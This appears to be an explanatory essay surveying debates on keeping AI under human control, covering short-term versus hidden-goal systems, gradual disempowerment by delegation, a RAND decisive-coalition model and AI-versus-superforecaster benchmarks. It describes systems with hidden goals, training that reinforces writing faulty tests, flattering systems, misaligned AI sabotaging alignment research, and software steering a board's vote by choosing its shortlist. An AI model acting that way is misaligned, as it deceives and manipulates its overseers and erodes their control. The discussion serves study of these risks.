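Edelman replied that a system with a hidden goal would have to work out on each task why scoring well served that goal, while a system that aimed at the task itself would get better with every example. He added that the hypothesis about key domains requires training to produce hidden goals extremely consistently, because if even some powerful systems come out with only short-term goals, people can use those. Christiano agreed that this would help a great deal, but people would still need to tell which systems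 had only short-term goals.

Another critic argued that a capable system would not need a long-term strategy. If ten-year plans don't work, it would choose short plans in areas where it has the edge, such as breaking into computer networks. This seems right, so long-range unpredictability is not enough to protect people. But Barak and Edelman class hacking with engineering, which short-term AI could also do for the defenders. They hope such AI will greatly increase the number of systems with mathematically proven security. Christiano thought computer security was one of the few areas where defenders could plausibly win against a more capable attacker. He was more worried about everything else people would have to defend, and about relying on AI defenders that might have the same faults as the attackers.

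### The essay's claims about AI since 2022

Several of Barak and Edelman's statements about AI systems are out of date. They wrote that reinforcement learning had seen very limited success outside games and other simple settings, but developers now routinely use it to train language models in programming, mathematics and the use of software tools. They described short-term AI as only partly developed and not yet able to replace software engineers, and they expected it to surpass people in fields such as software engineering and hacking over "the next few decades". Four years later, the evaluation group METR has found that models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Barak and Edelman were right about the direction of the change, but it came much faster than they expected.

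The argument about training has also lost some of its force. Language models are already skilled when they start reinforcement learning, so they reach far fewer dead ends. If p, the chance of a dead end at each step, is 0.1% instead of 5%, a model gets through 100 steps about 90% of the time and 1,000 steps about 37% of the time. The chance of success still falls exponentially, but training can now reward much longer tasks. The GPT-3 example is also less reassuring, because developers now reward models for whole tasks. If writing a faulty test at the start of a task makes the rest easier to pass, training can reinforce that behavior. The argument still applies when doing worse on one task helps only on another, as long as developers reward the tasks separately.

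A developer can't wait ten years to find out whether a business strategy deserved a reward, so it remains hard to train models directly on strategies that take years to play out. Christiano answered that such long training may not be necessary. Language models learned a fair amount about how the world changes over long periods by predicting the next word, and a developer could build on that knowledge with much shorter training.

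### Counting tools as part of human ability

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, where they argue that biology explains little of what people can do today. Modern people differ little from their distant ancestors in body and brain, but better knowledge and tools give them vastly more power over their surroundings. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools, so they see little sense in comparing it with people who don't have it.

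They admit that people are slow, and that in chess a human partner can do little better than defer to the program. But few real tasks depend on such speed. For those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and leave people in control of the whole system.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that in many tasks people are already close to the limit set by irreducible error, the error that even the best possible forecaster would make because events are partly random. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

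The dam shows what such a limit looks like. The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and what happened, with lower scores being better. If storms come at random in 20% of weeks, a forecaster who always gives 20% will average

0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.16

Someone who always says 30% will average 0.17. However clever a machine is, it can improve on the second forecaster by only 0.01.

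If people with tools do stay roughly level with AI, control becomes an engineering problem. Narayanan and Kapoor think that discussions of it concentrate too much on two extremes. At one extreme, people leave safety decisions to the AI system and rely on its good values. At the other, a person approves every action, which tends to turn the person into a rubber stamp or to make the firm lose to a less careful competitor. Many methods lie between these, and most come from older kinds of engineering. At the dam, they might look like this:

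- The software can move the gates but has no access to the agency's bank account or its power contracts.
- If the software fails, the gates go back to a simple fixed rule.
- A separate device stops any gate movement that would send more water downstream than the town can take.
- The software passes a decision to an engineer when it is very uncertain or the stakes are high.
- Inspectors test the whole arrangement before use and at regular intervals.

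Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to be this kind of supervision, along with specifying exactly what the machines should do. They expect firms to want supervision because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be profitable, and they want regulation to cover cases where that incentive is too weak. They leave out military AI, which is a large omission because armies have some of the strongest reasons to remove slow human checks.

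### Objections from the AI Futures Project

The most detailed reply is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves and become far more capable than people.

The AI Futures Project agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that some error is irreducible but sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level. It compares their view to seeing that the fastest runner reaches 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light. Someone looking for the best possible forecaster in 1980 would have pointed to professional pundits. Researchers later found superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts, and then found better ways to combine many people's forecasts, each time beating a record that had looked like a limit.

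The dam example supports part of this objection. Suppose better weather data shows that a fifth of weeks have a 60% chance of a storm and the rest have a 10% chance. Storms are as common as before, but the best possible Brier score falls from 0.16 to 0.12, so that 0.04 of error was irreducible only for a forecaster without the data.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explaining that they never meant a fixed number. Better polls improve forecasts, and so can research done with AI. But people can use these improvements too, so progress in AI improves human forecasts as well as AI forecasts. They think forecasting differs from chess because huge amounts of calculation add little, and trained people with fairly simple tools can get almost all the useful information from the data.

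This reply makes their view harder to test. A team that copies every forecast from an AI system will match the system perfectly but contribute nothing. A fairer test is whether the team does better than the system alone. In chess, teams stopped being able to do this. The original prediction was about people with simple automated tools, and researchers can test that directly.

The AI Futures Project also objects to relying on control without alignment, which means making sure that the systems have acceptable goals. It supports audits and access limits while AI is near the human level, and agrees that they might work indefinitely if AI never got much further. But it thinks they would fail against a far more capable system. Good passwords keep out ordinary criminals, but an intelligence agency facing a hostile state also has to make sure that its own employees aren't working for the enemy. Narayanan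 and Kapoor, by contrast, say that control without alignment doesn't even seem particularly hard. Their confidence depends on their prediction that AI won't get far ahead of people with tools, so it can't also be evidence for that prediction.

Researchers also disagree about how fast AI will spread. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety concerns to slow its use wherever mistakes are costly. They looked at about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behavior or outcomes, such as judging criminal risk, and found that most still rely on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They also describe a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The AI Futures Project replies that doctors have bypassed their institutions, and cites a study in which 76% used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It believes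 the most aggressive users, above all AI companies, governments and armed forces, will set the pace.

It predicts that AI companies in particular will use their systems to build better ones, starting a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years that would overturn any estimate of what AI cannot do. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think such a loop would settle the matter, because many of the limits on a system's power are outside the system. A better design doesn't remove laws, permissions or the time it takes to run an experiment on people.

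### The position in late 2026

That November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which also announced a new research group, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how fast society is transformed.

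Kapoor and colleagues place themselves between two groups. One, which includes many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics, expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. The other treats existing professions and rules as fixed and wants AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to survive but also to change. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, clinical trials will hold back the benefits, so the researchers want to find out whether trials can safely become faster.

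Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed self-improvement in 2025, but the new group plans to measure progress towards it. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended tasks. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote. The researchers plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models.

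The gap matters for control because the tasks that Barak and Edelman expected people to keep, choosing goals and judging long strategies, are open-ended. If the gap closes, people's control will rest mainly on limits outside the machines. Kapoor and colleagues want alignment to be only one of many defenses, and call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of them. But they also want to remove some of the obstacles that slow AI down. Faster drug trials need not reduce people's control if people still decide which drugs to approve. But if an agency saves time by letting software make that decision, it also removes a limit on the software's power.

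## The case that control would pass to machines by delegation

A drug agency that saves time by letting software approve new medicines may be making a reasonable choice. According to the delegation view, if thousands of institutions made choices like this one, machines would take over the work that gives people influence over the economy, the state and culture, and people would gradually lose that influence even if no system sought power. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) call this gradual disempowerment.

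The process might still be quick. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, compares "gradual" to the "slow" in "slow takeoff", which only means slower than the usual scenario of a sudden takeover.

### Why institutions serve people

Institutions serve people partly because laws and values require them to, and partly because they need people's work, money and consent. A firm needs staff and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers who will follow orders. People can refuse to fill these roles, so even a ruler who doesn't care about them has a reason to keep them fairly content.

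The water agency is in this position. If households pay most of its bills, the board can't ignore them in a drought, and if the gate operators walk out, nobody runs the dam. Now suppose the agency replaces the operators with software that is cheaper and judges floods better, and a data center comes to buy most of the water and power. Each decision makes sense when the board makes it. The board still has the same legal duties to the town, but in the next drought it will depend most on keeping the data center as a customer.

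The board would also find it hard to delegate only part of the work. An agency that kept its human operators on principle would have to charge more than its neighbor, and the data center might move. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure almost everywhere, including in art and companionship.

### The economy, the state and culture

In the economy, people would lose wages and their part in deciding what to buy, build and invest in. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this might happen. Systems that invest at machine speed send money to whatever suits machines, and the businesses that serve people run short of capital. Governments notice only when one of these businesses collapses, and then they focus on emergency relief.

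The state would come to rely on AI more than on its citizens' work for tax revenue, which would give it less reason to look after them. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI models, compares this to a rentier state, which lives on oil or other resources instead of its citizens' labor. The paper overstates the comparison when it claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Many Saudis live well but have little say over their government, so the country illustrates lost influence better than lost income. Norway also has a great deal of oil but is still a democracy, perhaps because its institutions were strong before the oil came. That supports the paper's advice to pass the tax early, while governments still need workers.

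Governments also need people to carry out orders, and people can refuse, leak or stall. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that a perfectly obedient AI bureaucracy would let leaders "wear the state like an exoskeleton". In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, which doesn't require a bad leader, politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, then have the systems draft and carry out those laws, until the state works efficiently with almost no role for citizens.

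Harmful ideas have had a natural check, because a movement that persuaded its followers to stop farming would have died out when they starved. If machines do the farming, ideas that are bad for people can spread without that check. Machines would also make most of the songs, news and arguments that people come across.

Losing control in one of these areas makes it harder to keep in the others. A government that no longer needs workers has less reason to tax AI for their benefit, and people with less money have less influence over what the culture industry produces. In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay by the researcher Tom Davidson, one of Kulveit's co-authors worries most about culture. If the belief spreads that it is good to hand power to AI quickly, people will give up control faster in every other area.

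The early stages of this transfer would be hard to tell apart from the future that Barak and Edelman hope for. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that people working without AI will lose out to people working with AI assistants before they compete with machines acting alone. The success of such teams today is therefore consistent with both views.

### Counting who can decide

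In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), Moon and Boudreaux of RAND, an American research organisation, propose a way to measure the process. Their model comes from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, and its main concept is the decisive coalition. Under the standard definition, given in *Agenda manipulation-proofness, stalemates, and redundant elicitation in preference aggregation* (2022), a coalition is decisive if the group's decision follows its members' preference whenever they all prefer one option to another. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would no longer be decisive without any one of its members.

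Suppose the dam's board has five members and decides by majority. Any three members voting together can carry a vote. Larger groups can too, but they include members they don't need, so the minimal coalitions are the groups of three, of which there are 5 × 4 × 3 / (3 × 2 × 1) = 10.

Moon and Boudreaux use three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also describe three ways AI can reduce human agency. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people have a deciding role. If the board shrank from five people to three, two could decide anything, and the number of minimal coalitions would fall from ten to three. In AI enfranchisement, machines gain a say. The table shows what happens to the ten coalitions as machines replace members of the five-seat board.

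| Machines on the board | Coalitions of people only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of machines only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

People lose much of their control over a five-member board before machines hold the three seats needed for a majority, so checking only for all-machine majorities would miss this loss. When machines hold two seats, the three people can outvote them only if all three agree. If the machines are copies of one model and always vote alike, and each person independently is equally likely to vote either way, the machines get their way seven times out of eight.

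In the model's terminal state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That coalition could be one machine or a human dictator. By the standard definition, it could also be a board of five people who act only when they all agree, since the whole board is their only decisive coalition. Interpreting the number of coalitions therefore requires knowing who belongs to them.

In the third pathway, AI agenda control, a system leaves out options without interfering with the voters. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the subtlest of the three pathways because people don't know about the missing options.

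A system can even steer the result with options that everyone knows about. Suppose an all-human board has to choose between raising the dam, paying farmers to let their fields flood, and deepening the river. Two members prefer the plans in that order. Two others prefer the farmers' plan, then the river, then the dam. The fifth prefers the river, then the dam, then the farmers' plan. Software with no vote picks two plans for the board to choose from:

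- Between the dam and the farmers' plan, the dam wins 3–2.
- Between the farmers' plan and the river, the farmers' plan wins 4–1.
- Between the river and the dam, the river wins 3–2.

The software can get any of the three plans adopted without giving false information, even though all ten minimal coalitions consist entirely of people. Preferences aren't always cyclical like this, but even when one plan would beat both of the others, the software can keep it off the shortlist.

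A better voting rule would not easily solve the problem. The independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition from social choice theory, is meant to stop whoever sets the agenda from changing the result. Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, a voting rule can meet this condition, respect unanimous preferences and always produce a consistent ranking only if it makes one member a dictator. The board could more simply have someone else draw up a second shortlist, or ask to see what the software rejected.

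Moon and Boudreaux recommend tests for all three pathways, and minimum levels of human participation where the stakes are high. Boudreaux also suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks a system controls. A low override rate is ambiguous, since the system may rarely be wrong. Researchers can use the model to decide what to measure, but not to predict whether or how quickly those measures will change.

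### Owners and voters

Davidson finds the economic argument unconvincing. Even if nobody earns wages, people will still own the companies, land and computers, and they can have AI systems invest for them. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it. For example, if AI systems received 80% of all income and the state took half of that for its citizens, people would still have 60%. People with money would also still decide which culture makes money.

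In the comments, Kulveit replied that property and taxes both depend on the state, so people would have to rely on the state more just as it came to need them less. Davidson asked why they would rely on it more than they do now, when it already enforces every property right. One answer is that a worker who loses her savings can still earn money, while a pensioner who loses her pension may go hungry. Davidson also suggests giving everyone a sum to invest and letting them spend only the returns, so that incomes would not depend on a new political decision every year. That would help, though the state could still confiscate the investments.

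Kulveit also doubts that holding formal power means keeping real power. Britain still collects taxes in the name of the king, who once had a large say in setting and spending them and now has almost none. Another reader pointed out that this change involved open conflict. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, James II lost the throne, and later kings gave up their powers with those examples in mind. The British case therefore shows that an office can survive after losing its power, but it is poor evidence that power can be lost without conflict.

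Davidson's main argument is that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies will hear about any danger to their own position if their systems are honest, and can act on it. Davidson therefore expects power to end up with a small group, and guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This is little comfort for most people, because ordinary workers and voters lose their influence whether control passes to a small group or to machines.

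Even leaders might be unable to stop this delegation. Suppose two firms each control half of an economy. If one hands its decisions to a fast system with slightly wrong goals, it ends up with 55% and its rival with 25%, while the other 20% goes to purposes no person has. If both do it, each ends up with 30% and people lose the remaining 40%. Each firm does better by delegating, whatever the other does, but if both delegate, each has less than it started with.

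Davidson replies that firms and states play this game repeatedly, that there are few of them, and that AI could help them reach an agreement. But Davidson also gives the strongest case for the other side. The people who would have to agree include hundreds of officials and executives, some of whom hate each other. A country can't verify another's AI without inspecting its training data and code, which the other won't show. Kulveit's co-author adds that the parties would have to agree on how to divide the gains, and there is no obviously right way to do that. After writing this case, Davidson found it more convincing than expected, but still thought such a large change unlikely.

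### Machines that act for people

Another objection is that delegating doesn't have to mean losing control, since the dam's board can achieve its goals without operating the gates itself. Davidson goes further and says it could be a grave mistake to keep decisions from well-aligned AI, since people are often selfish and incompetent. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that AI agents could detect manipulation and organise citizens against governments or companies that overreach.

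Kulveit answers that the outcome depends on whom the systems serve. A government's AI might be aligned to the state as an institution, in which case officials would gradually start to rubber-stamp its decisions. Or it might be aligned to the president personally, which would turn a republic into a dictatorship. The dam has the same problem, because software designed to protect the agency's accounts would treat the data center very differently from software designed to serve the town. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't foresee this and change the system's goals. They could, if they still understood the institution well enough to see what was wrong and rivals gave them time to fix it.

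Davidson also doubts that AI would stay aligned enough not to seize power but not enough to look after people. Fairly well aligned systems could do years' worth of research on improving their own alignment, so the problem should shrink. Badly aligned systems might sabotage that research, but that is the kind of risk the superintelligence view describes. Davidson's argument is weakest on demand, because customers may prefer systems that flatter them, and companies may prefer systems that don't criticise the company. Developers would then have little reason to sell an honest adviser, even though they knew how to build one.

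### Whether people would fight back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the process worse and omit feedback that slows it down. Societies seldom accept changes like these passively, because people interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls both China's economy and its AI companies, so a uniform worldwide loss of control seems unlikely.

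This is a good criticism of forecasts that only extend the current trend, but the examples also illustrate Kulveit and colleagues' point. The writers had leverage because the studios needed scripts, and a strike would put much less pressure on studios once a machine could write them. The textile workers had less leverage, and Jedlička admits that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. Resistance would have its best chance early, while employers and governments still depend on people. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI-equipped security forces could later contain a revolt.

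A related objection, from Davidson, is that people can study a slow problem and respond as it develops, with AI to help them. RAND's Boudreaux gives two reasons they might respond too late: they may have lost the skills they need to take decisions back, and removing machines from many institutions at once would be costly. Under the definition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a loss of influence counts as permanent disempowerment only if people have also lost every realistic way to restore it.

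### The claim that people never steered

Some critics reject the premise that humanity is in control now. TU Wien's *Are We Losing Control?* calls it "patently absurd" to think that 7.8 billion people collectively control anything. *The Ride of Our Lives* compares humanity to children on an amusement park ride with an ornamental steering wheel. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' assume a society that functions better than ours does.

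The delegation argument requires only that institutions respond to people to some extent, as factories did when their workers won shorter hours and governments did when they built sewers. This can be true even though nobody chose the Industrial Revolution or planned where it would lead. If institutions have never cared much about people, then people have been protected more by institutions' need for their work and taxes, and machines would remove that need.

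## Whether machines forecast events as well as the best people

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting is one of the few claims in this debate that a contest can test. The superintelligence view depends on machines foreseeing events much better than any team of people. The delegation view requires only that machines be as accurate as an institution's staff and cheaper, because the institution then has a reason to hand over its forecasting. Two ongoing contests, ForecastBench and FutureEval, compare the best AI systems with some of the best human forecasters. In 2026 the AI systems roughly matched the people in both, but neither contest has shown the machines to be clearly better.

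### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the dam's board asks whether the lake will fill next month, whether power prices will rise and whether the farmers will sue. The lake fills, prices don't rise and nobody sues.

| Forecaster | Lake fills | Prices rise | Farmers sue | Brier score | Brier Index |
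|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 30% | 10% | (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.047 | 78 |
| Fair | 90% | 60% | 20% | (0.01 + 0.36 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.137 | 63 |
| Always 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 50 |
| Always certain | 100% | 100% | 0% | (0 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.333 | 42 |

The forecaster who is always certain gets two questions out of three right but scores worse than one who gives every question a 50% chance. The last column uses ForecastBench's scale, which Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, gives as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher scores are better.

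According to Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), the typical superforecaster scores 68.9 on that scale and the best specialised AI system scores 68.8. Ordinary people average 62.8, and language models with no special tuning score a little over 61. Even the best forecasters are closer to guessing than to perfect foresight. As Harford points out, someone could earn 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to everything that happened and a 31.1% chance to everything that didn't.

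### How a forecasting system works

The specialised systems are language models combined with software built for forecasting. The system from Cassi AI, a forecasting company, breaks a question into sub-questions, writes search queries for them, and discards old or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts from the remaining results, and another model uses their reasoning to produce a final probability.

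In Murphy's own system, the model keeps a short written record of its current probability, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. It runs a search or looks up data, reads the result and revises the record, repeating these steps up to ten times. The system runs this whole process five times from scratch and averages the answers. In one example, all five runs started at 50% but drifted far apart because different searches turned up different evidence. Averaging makes the forecast depend less on which pages a single run happened to find.

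Much of the machines' advantage comes from research. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, writes that a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he describes Preseen's agent reading election results in Amharic from the files of Ethiopia's election board. *FutureEval*, the forecasting website Metaculus' overview of the contest it runs, estimates that good scaffolding is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying model.

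Many earlier claims that AI had caught up with human forecasters came from backtests, which ask a system to forecast events that have already happened. Its search results can then reveal the answer. Murphy used four layers of filters to prevent this, but an audit still found later information in 1.5% of the search results that got through. The comparison can also be unfair in other ways. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such studies, describes a model with a Brier score of 0.0934, against 0.0952 for a human crowd (lower is better). But only the model's forecasts had been statistically corrected, and without the correction it scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. ForecastBench and FutureEval avoid leaks by asking about events that haven't happened yet.

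### ForecastBench in July 2026

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute's president is Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who coined the term "superforecaster".

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated data. An example from the institute's earlier post *How well can large language models predict the future?* is whether the Philippines will have more riots over 30 days than its recent average. The other half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 casualties among uniformed personnel by the end of September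 2025. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill, because looking up a lot of numbers improves scores on dataset questions.

Cassi's system came top, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind also reached parity with the superforecasters. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, so if its system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. The other two companies' entries had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. A high p-value is weak evidence of equality, since a contest with too few questions would produce one even if the two sides differed. AI had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July Cassi's system became the first to rank above them on market questions too.

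The institute's main caveat concerns the human forecasts. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, an independent analysis of the benchmark's data, counts 39 superforecasters who forecast once, on 21 July 2024. The AI systems have answered different questions since then, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty, using what it calls "a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable over time". The institute also says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, and Harford wrote in his October column that the new human forecasts were still being gathered.

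The adjustment makes the published scores easy to misread. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. In August they trailed the AI system Cassi by 75.6 to 76.6. Their index fell even though their forecasts still dated from 2024, because the index depends on the whole pool of questions and the newer ones were harder. The market price on the day forecasts were due is a better baseline for measuring AI progress. Matching that price would have earned 76.3 in April, slightly more than the best AI system scored, but only 72.3 in August, well below Cassi. AI systems therefore improved more over those months than the rise from 75.8 to 76.6 suggests.

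### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections in *Not So Fast* (July 2026) are specific enough to check. The superforecasters of 2024 worked mostly alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers as news comes in. Good Judgment cites a randomised trial in which teams consistently beat individuals. It also objects to the choice of questions. For example, "Will Messi score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup?" counts as a market question, though a sports database provides much of the answer and it isn't the kind of forecast a government pays for.

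One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum made the opposite complaint, that ForecastBench favors people by comparing a single model with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters. A crowd's median usually beats most of its members. The complaint is fair for a single language model, but it applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

Good Judgment's most serious objection is that a system could score well on ForecastBench's market questions by copying the market price. ForecastBench shows entrants a recent price for these questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

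### Beating the market price

In August, Dominus compared 423,396 forecasts with market prices. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, since some of the 527 would look impressive by luck.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. On the 57 market questions from the human round that have an answer, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083, which was 0.017 better than the market's 0.100. Cassi beat the market by 0.022, on different questions. Dominus argues that these two should be tested without the allowance for luck, because other people had singled them out beforehand. Both then pass, with p-values of 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters. This argument is more convincing for the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi because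 it was already at the top of the table, so the data Dominus tested still include some of the good luck that may have put it there.

The test is also harsher than Dominus's headline suggests. The headline refers to the price that forecasters "were shown", but the scores compare each forecast with the price on the due date. Entrants saw a price from ten days earlier, which was a little less accurate. Of 273 entries on the leaderboard, 69 scored better than a copy of the older price would have, though Dominus did not test how many did so by luck.

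The result is much clearer for ordinary language models, which do worse than the market price even when they are given it. ForecastBench's own baseline models score 51.5 on market questions when they don't see the price, barely better than always answering 50%. Seeing the price raises their score to 68.1, still less than the 70.9 they would get by copying it. In Murphy's backtest on 200 market questions, neither Murphy's system nor any of three rivals, including Cassi's, reliably beat the market price. Murphy's system did beat a simple baseline overall, but mostly because of its forecasts on the dataset questions.

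The human forecasters also saw market prices. One superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Copying prices therefore doesn't explain why AI matched people. But a good score on market questions may owe more to the traders than to the forecaster. Half of these questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which left forecasters little to add.

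The institute had already published the effect of showing prices, and Dominus mainly objects to how other people use the institute's scores. When Dominus asked about the scoring rule, the institute explained that tournament systems have their own tools, so the due-date price is the right standard for them. Dominus recommends that the leaderboard show the score a system would get by copying prices.

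Good Judgment also points to a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did only about as well as the market. According to its explanations, the system relied heavily on market trackers. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, the market put it in the low 90s, and the AI was at one point below 90%. The difference is small, since raising a forecast from 92% to 100% for an event that happens improves the Brier score by 0.0064. A single decision also can't show whether the superforecasters' extra confidence was skill.

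### Metaculus professionals against the best bots

FutureEval, described in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026), avoids the problem of old human forecasts by giving people and machines the same questions in the same season. Ten professionals with strong records on the site get three days for each question, and the bots answer in the last hour and a half without seeing the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their results on a separate set of questions, so luck on the comparison questions can't affect which bots it picks. It then combines each side's forecasts, taking the median on yes-or-no questions.

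The bot team's score on a question is

100 × ln(b / p)

where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what actually happened. Zero is a draw and a negative score is a win for the professionals. The last column of the table translates each season's average into a single question on which the professionals gave 70% to the right answer.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | Bots' equivalent of the professionals' 70% |
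|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 63% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 59% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 | 70% |

The summer score comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and its interval is estimated from the reported p-value of 0.935. The intervals for the two 2026 seasons lie entirely above the one for Q2 2025, so the bots clearly improved between mid-2025 and 2026. Good Judgment's remark in July that the professionals had won every season "by a large margin" is therefore out of date.

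The intervals are too wide to show whether the bots or the professionals are better now. The summer result is compatible with the bots typically giving anywhere from about 6% less to about 6% more probability than the professionals to what happened. The change from −1.25 to −0.26 isn't evidence of further progress either, because a change that small could easily be chance.

As individuals, the professionals still did better than the bots. In the spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. In the summer, four did, and professionals took six of the top ten places. One likely reason the two teams could still be level is that the professionals could see and discuss each other's forecasts. Each one's score already included some of the benefit of teamwork, so combining their forecasts added less than it did for the bots, which worked separately. In the spring, the best bot alone scored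 −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weak bots made the team's score worse, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

Metaculus also runs the Metaculus Cup, in which people and bots compete on one leaderboard. Preseen's system came third in the spring of 2026. On 20 August, with the summer cup still running, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville, who had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people, now thinks they are close. But he compares these placings to exhibition results, and with so many entrants, some will finish high by luck.

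### The prediction so far

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held up so far, though by a much smaller margin than in 2025. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on ordinary questions. The evidence supports "equal", but the only evidence for "beat" is Cassi's narrow lead on market questions over people who forecast two years earlier, and some high places in an open tournament.

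Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was especially about teams of people with simple tools. ForecastBench's superforecasters did not work as a team, so their results are a weak test of it. The Metaculus professionals are closer to the people the prediction described, and they perform on par with the bots.

If irreducible error does limit accuracy to near the human level, the bots' scores should now flatten. The two 2026 seasons look flat, but their intervals are too wide to tell a limit from slow progress. Forecasters have expected AI to go further. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster in a survey published in February 2026 expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Many superforecasters added that this would prove little, for much the same reasons Good Judgment gives.

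Even if the prediction is right, it gives institutions little reason to keep human forecasters because, as Alexander notes, a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

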